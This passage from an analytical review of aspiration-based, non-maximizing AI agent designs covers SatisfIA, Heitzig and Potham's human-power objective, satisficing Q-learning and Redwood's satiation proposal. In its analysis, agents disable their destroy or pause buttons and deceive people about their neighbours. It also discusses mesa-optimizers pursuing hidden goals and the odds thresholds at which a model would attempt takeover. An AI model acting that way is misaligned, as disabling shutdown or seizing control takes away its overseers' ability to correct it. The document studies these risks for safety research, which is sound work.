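Heitzig and Potham also analysed an agent with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most parameter combinations, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, because the button gives the person another choice and a pause is temporary. But it disables this button too if it expects pauses to be frequent or its help to be very valuable. In a numerical example where its help is worth 10 bits, it disables the pause button if the probability of a pause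 is above about 1 in 11.

The true limit may be much lower. The calculation gives a person with $y$ bits of power a score of $-y^{-\xi\eta}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent avoids periods of low power. But Heitzig and Potham's own definition of long-term power implies a score of $-2^{-\xi\eta y}$. With that score and $\xi = \eta = 1$, the agent disables the pause button once the probability exceeds roughly $1/(2^d - 1)$, where $d$ is the number of bits its help is worth. For 10 bits, this is about 1 in 1,000.

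The agent might also deceive people about each other. For example, everyone will have more options if the fish survive, so the agent could falsely persuade fishers that their neighbours will report anyone who overfishes. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about others and what the agent predicts.

The agent could gain power without seeking it, for instance by doing research that only it can fully understand. The objective measures only human power, so it penalizes the agent's gain only if people lose power as a result. Heitzig originally demanded that no agent acquire too much power. He and Potham now call it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human power grows as well.

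Heitzig and Potham defend the side effects in general by saying that each occurs only when it increases human power according to their measure. But people would have most reason to destroy the agent if its measure or world model were wrong, and its own calculation would then be a poor reason to stop them. They suggest that the agent could assume a small risk of breaking down or becoming corrupted, so that it doesn't make people too dependent on it. That assumption might also give it a reason to leave the destroy button alone.

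### Whether more power is what people want

Critics of an earlier, simpler proposal to maximize human empowerment objected that people don't always want as much power as possible. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up other options for pleasure. A defender of that proposal conceded that an agent concerned only with empowerment would always prefer to keep the options. Heitzig and Potham's agent would serve the meal eventually, because a goal it never lets people reach adds nothing to their power. But it has an incentive to delay anything irreversible, and the pleasure of the meal has no value in its objective.

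Tarsney's doubt about comparing an agent's power without knowing what it wants applies to people too. If the list of possible goals distinguishes a thousand flavours of ice cream but only two election results, a free choice of ice cream counts as about 10 bits of power and deciding the election as 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a list can distort the measure. One alternative they consider is to treat every state in the world model as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world. The agent's designers therefore still make choices that favour some people's interests over others', even though nobody has to tell the agent what to aim for.

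### Whether the new objective breaks the old rule

SatisfIA's original rule was that an agent should not maximize functions of the world's state, and *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* calls this rule its primary hypothesis. Long-term human power is such a function, so an agent that always chose the action with the highest score for it would break the rule.

Heitzig and Potham's agent maximizes softly instead. It chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate, in bits, of long-term human power after that action. The agent acts at random when $\beta$, the "degree of maximization", is 0, and approaches a maximizer as $\beta$ grows. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta$ finite for essentially the same reason Heitzig originally argued against maximizing: their measure almost certainly misses some important aspects of power, and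 full maximization might drive these to undesirable levels.

The softness may not give much protection. At $\beta = 5$, the final value in the grid world, the agent is 32 times as likely to choose an action worth one extra bit. It is $2^{50}$ (about a quadrillion) times as likely to choose one worth 10 extra bits, so the randomness matters only when the scores are close. A lower $\beta$ makes the agent less extreme but more likely to choose worse actions. At $\beta = 1$, it takes the worse of two actions that differ by one bit a third of the time.

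The agent doesn't always take the best-scoring action, so it isn't strictly a maximizer. It still looks like a real departure from SatisfIA's design, where soft preferences only had to select among actions compatible with a moderate target. The soft preference is now the whole goal, and more human power is always better. Heitzig could answer that slightly mismeasuring power is less dangerous than slightly mismeasuring welfare, because people who keep their power can correct the agent's mistakes. That is plausible, but less so if the agent disables its destroy button.

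Heitzig and Potham also consider using power as a constraint, which would be much closer to an aspiration. In one version, the agent may take an action only if the expected future is at least as good, by its measure, as one in which human power stays at its present level. Within that limit, it would help its current user. This would remove the incentive to increase human power without end. But the agent might have no permissible action if human power is bound to fall, and somebody would again have to decide who the user is. Dima and colleagues' guarantee wouldn't directly apply either, because it assumes that the agent can assign each step a fixed change in every metric, and a person's power at any step depends on what the agent will do later.

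Heitzig and Potham next plan to develop algorithms that estimate power when the world model is too large for exact calculation. They also call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments and, most importantly, for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail. The agent could also gradually learn which goals people actually have and give those goals more weight. This could reduce the distortion from a badly chosen list of goals, but it would bring back the guesses about human goals that Heitzig and Potham set out to avoid.

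## Whether learned systems and competing developers would keep to the design

### Learning to hit a target

The guarantee for SatisfIA's algorithm assumes an agent that already knows how its environment works. A real agent has to learn this, and the project began with learning agents. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) reports the first experiments, from a two-month internship under Heitzig.

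Dumas adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total reward each action will lead to and corrects its estimates as it gains experience. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Dumas's first version instead aimed for a value a fixed fraction, λ, of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, and chose randomly between two actions when no single action's estimate matched that value. The agent is a minimizer at λ = 0 and a maximizer at λ = 1.

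This turned out to be a poor way to specify a goal, because the designer can't tell from λ how much reward the agent will get. Suppose an agent gets 20 apples if it makes two right choices in a row, and none otherwise. The second choice is then worth 20λ apples and the whole task λ × 20λ, so an agent with λ = 0.5 gets 5 apples on average, not 10. Dumas gives an example with the same formula. Reward is proportional to λ if actions affect only the immediate payoff, but in most tasks they also affect later payoffs.

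The experiments used neural networks for the estimates and showed the same pattern. Reward rose linearly with λ in a bandit task, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with noisy payoffs. It rose roughly with the square of λ in boat racing, a small grid where the boat gains 3 points for crossing an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 for any other move. In a third task, crossing an empty room to reach the exit, the curve also looked quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1. At that setting the agent is an ordinary maximizer, so the underlying learning method caused some of the trouble.

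Dumas then let the user set the expected total directly. After each step, the agent updated this target by aspiration propagation, which preserves the target's relative position in the feasible range. A simpler rule is to subtract each reward from the target, but this can make the agent overshoot on average. Suppose an agent has a target of 10, and its first action yields either 15 or 1 with equal probability. After getting 1, it can still collect the missing 9, but after getting 15, it cannot lower its total, so it averages 12.5. Aspiration propagation avoids this if the estimates are right.

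In practice, the simpler rule was more stable. Dumas also tried blends of the two, and only those close to plain subtraction came near their targets. Rescaling was less stable because it needs accurate values, whereas a maximizer only has to rank its actions correctly. If two actions are worth 3 and 8 but the agent estimates them at 1 and 2, a maximizer will still choose the better one. An agent with a target of 5 will also choose it, because both estimates are below 5, and will get 8 instead.

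Something like this happened in the bandit task. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents, though designed not to maximize, began each episode by maximizing and overshot their targets. Later they compensated by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode. As random exploration faded out, they got stuck and missed their targets on average.

The last version trained two agents with different values of λ and used their estimates as the ends of the range. After 100,000 steps in boat racing and the bandit task, both agents had settled on their final behaviour, but their estimates were still too low for rescaling to work well. Someone who only watched the agents act would therefore have stopped training too early. After 1 million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction, whose results had not changed.

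This version also did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected that one agent had mostly learned about staying in the top-left corner and the other about heading for the exit, so their estimates were incompatible, but did not test this. Dumas concluded that the method showed promise in bandit tasks but was not yet stable enough to replace maximizing agents.

Heitzig's team blamed the learning algorithms more than the aspirations and switched to planning with a finished world model, which worked much better. In 2024, Dima and colleagues argued that learning could be reintroduced, because reinforcement learning can approximate the reference policies their algorithm needs. They say preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest this is viable, but they give no numbers. Learning would also add other work. For example, the agent would have to learn the transition probabilities on which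 disordering potential depends.

### When the world model is wrong

An agent that plans still needs accurate numbers, which now have to come from its world model. In the earlier worked example, an agent with a target of 5 reached state A or state B with equal probability and set itself new targets of 1.5 in A and 8.5 in B. It had calculated that B allowed totals from 4 to 16. Suppose the true maximum in B is only 8. The agent then can't reach 8.5, and if it gets as close as it can, it will maximize. It gets 8 in B and 1.5 in A, for an average of 4.75 instead of 5.

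Missing the target by 0.25 does little harm, but the agent also maximizes whenever it lands in B, which is more worrying because its user asked for something moderate. The opposite error, underestimating what its actions achieve, is no safer because it makes the agent overshoot, as in the bandit task.

A designer could tell the agent to stop and ask for help when its target becomes unreachable. That would work in B if the agent noticed the error on arrival, but not if its model stayed wrong.

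Heitzig and Potham worry that errors in the world model's training, its level of detail or the list of possible human goals could produce a model that is inaccurate but "convenient" for the agent. They call this "wishful thinking" and consider it a particular risk for the model of human behaviour. In their grid world, for instance, a robot that wrongly believed the person could open locked doors would overestimate the person's power and might never fetch the key.

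A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If thousands of household agents predict a bread shortage and buy early, the shops run out. Heitzig and Potham think that any world model used for decisions will sometimes have to make such predictions. They suggest that counterfactual questions, about what would happen under stated hypothetical conditions, might help. They leave the world model's training out of their theory.

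### Optimizers inside trained networks

A trained network may also have the wrong goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that uses internal search to pursue an objective of its own. Training rewards a network for its behavior, so a network that has the wrong objective can still score well if pursuing it leads to the right behavior during training.

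Suppose developers train a network to make 125 ml of tea, and every cup in training holds exactly 125 ml. A network that learns to fill the vessel to the brim gets a perfect score, but it will make ten litres if given a ten-litre bucket. The developers never asked for as much tea as possible, and they could not have detected the problem from the training results.

Heitzig requires a hand-written decision algorithm to keep such a search from emerging. This is stricter than the project's first approach, in which the policy was a trained network. In a 2023 comment on *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, a reader named Nathan suggested analysing such a network before using it. The project team replied that this is a good idea for policies simple enough to understand, and that for more complex ones, a second AI system could try to prove the policy unsafe.

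The rule doesn't cover the world model, which developers will still have to train. The concern that this model could contain an optimizer is inferred from the design rather than taken from a published critic. It almost certainly would contain one in a fairly harmless sense, because predicting a strong chess player's next move requires finding strong moves, and predicting what a company will do requires working out what is profitable.

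A world model whose predictions served some goal would be dangerous, because SatisfIA's hand-written algorithm treats those predictions as accurate, including the figures behind each action's safety loss. With β = 1, adding 10 to an action's loss divides its weight in the random draw by about 22,000. A model that exaggerated the loss of every action but one would in effect determine which action the algorithm selects.

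A mesa-optimizer seems less likely to arise in a model trained to predict than in a network trained to act, because training for accuracy doesn't directly reward a model for favouring one outcome over another. But predictions can influence events, so a model can also become more accurate by making the world easier to predict, which is already a kind of goal. Writing the decision algorithm by hand helps only as far as developers can trust the model it relies on.

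### Language models

Large language models are single trained networks, so SatisfIA's rule excludes them as decision-makers. This is a serious practical limitation because most current AI agents use a language model to choose actions.

The SatisfIA team considers the decision transformer, a network trained on records of past behaviour, the closest existing design. The user enters a desired total reward, and the network predicts the next action in an episode with that total. The desired total resembles an aspiration, although Dima and colleagues consider a single number too restrictive for many tasks. The decision rule is also learned in training and has no comparable guarantee.

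A network that perfectly imitates the episodes that earned a requested total can still miss that total on average. Suppose half of the recorded episodes used a safe action that always earned 5, and the other half used a gamble that earned 5 or 0 with equal probability. A third of the episodes that earned 5 were then gambles. A network that imitates those episodes when asked for 5 will gamble a third of the time and average about 4.2.

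A language model could instead serve only as the world model, while a hand-written algorithm chooses the actions. This fits Heitzig's design much better. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible human goals from what language models have learned about the world and about people in general, so that the agent needs no data on any particular person's goals.

Aspiration-based agents need an accurate world model. A language model may correctly predict which of two plans costs more and still be far off about what either one costs. The correct ranking would often be enough for a maximizer, but not for an agent with a target, as the Q-learning experiments showed. The algorithm also needs predictions for every state the agent might reach. With ten actions per step, a 20-step task has $10^{20}$ possible action sequences, so the approach is infeasible unless most of them lead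 to the same few states or the designers find a good approximation.

The easiest option is to put the limits in the prompt. A language model may well follow them, but the prompt doesn't determine how the network chooses its actions. Following a limit once is also easier than following it for hundreds of steps.

Developers could train a model to pursue bounded goals, but the obvious reward brings maximization back. Say the model earns $r_1$ points if the tea is within the requested range and $r_0$ if it is not. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is

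$$p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$$

If each attempt earns a fixed number of points for success and another for failure, the expected score is linear in the success rate $p$. The best rate is then either 0% or 100%, unless success and failure earn the same, so no choice of points favors 95% over every other rate, and the margin for failure that Heitzig wants disappears. To reward a 95% success rate, developers would have to score many attempts together, for example by the squared difference between the observed rate and 95%. Even then, the trained network could be a mesa-optimizer, a system that optimizes for an objective of its own, which may differ from the one it was trained on.

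*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes a very different proposal. It is meant for models that have already developed unintended preferences in training, such as a desire for high scores. Developers would satisfy the preferences that require few resources, as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control. The model could go on maximizing, but it would have little left to gain.

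The developers would look for a payment that the model values as much as, say, a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most. If all its unintended wants are cheap, the model should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability that the developers will keep their word. If it thinks they are 80% likely to keep their word, the threshold is about 79%.

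Unlike Heitzig's design, satisfying the unintended motivations that are easy to satisfy could work with existing networks. But it doesn't address ambitious goals, and may even make them more influential. If 90% of a model's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% leaves the desire for power to drive the model's behavior.

The proposal includes a trial of two conversations with the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The trial offered the model a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model picked the donation once and declined to choose once, and it generally denied having such preferences. Two conversations are far too few to show whether the method works.

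### Competing with maximizers

Yonatan, the commenter who had raised the coherence argument, also told Heitzig that a non-maximizing system would still need to be very powerful, because a technique that only makes AI weak wouldn't solve the problem. Heitzig replied that a non-maximizing agent isn't necessarily weak, since one that stops short of a proxy's maximum may serve people better. His team's household simulation supports this when the proxy's errors are large.

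The reply works if customers can tell what they are getting. A further objection follows from Heitzig's own argument, though it doesn't come from a published critic. Developers compete on proxies that buyers and investors can measure, such as profit or test scores. An equally capable maximizer will normally do better on these proxies, even if it does worse on everything else.

Competition would also push developers to set aspirations near the top of the feasible range, where there are few ways to meet them and so little room to choose a safer one. Customers who compare systems only by a single performance score will not accept a system that scores 5 if a rival's maximizer scores 10.

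In Heitzig's example, two rivals outdo each other by ever smaller amounts. They stay below the maximum only because both hold back. If one goes straight to the maximum, the other must do the same or lose.

Targets can have commercial advantages too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) presents a learning method that puts reaching an aspiration level ahead of maximizing reward and adjusts exploration to how much of the target the agent has achieved. The method is motivated by the fact that exploring in search of the maximum often takes a lot of resources. This might persuade some developers who don't care about safety to use targets. However, Dumas notes that some researchers have used satisficing in order to maximize reward, so developers can adopt the technique and still build maximizers.

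Heitzig plans to study mixed populations of maximizing and non-maximizing agents, including the tipping points at which one kind might displace the other. He also wants to design evolutionarily stable strategies for non-maximizing agents that cooperate to punish maximizers. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy would do worse than the agents already using it, and so could not spread.

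Suppose, in a simple example that is not Heitzig's, that a maximizer gains 2 points in every encounter, but each non-maximizer it meets fines it 5 points and loses 1 point by doing so. If a share $x$ of all agents are non-maximizers, a maximizer averages $2 - 5x$ points and a non-maximizer averages $-(1-x)$. These are equal at $x = 1/2$. Maximizers die out above that share and take over below it, so punishment works only if most agents are already non-maximizers.

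Each agent also does better by leaving the punishing to others. An agent that neither maximizes nor punishes scores 0, which is more than punishers score as long as any maximizers are around. Punishers also have to recognize maximizers. SatisfIA defines a maximizer by its decision algorithm, which a competitor normally can't inspect. Finally, punishers would need enough power to impose an effective fine, which is hard to reconcile with Heitzig's demand that no agent become too powerful.

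No results from this part of the agenda seem to have appeared. As of January 2026, none of the five posts in SatisfIA's series on aspiration-based designs was devoted to competition between agents, and Heitzig and Potham's theory of human power includes only one robot.
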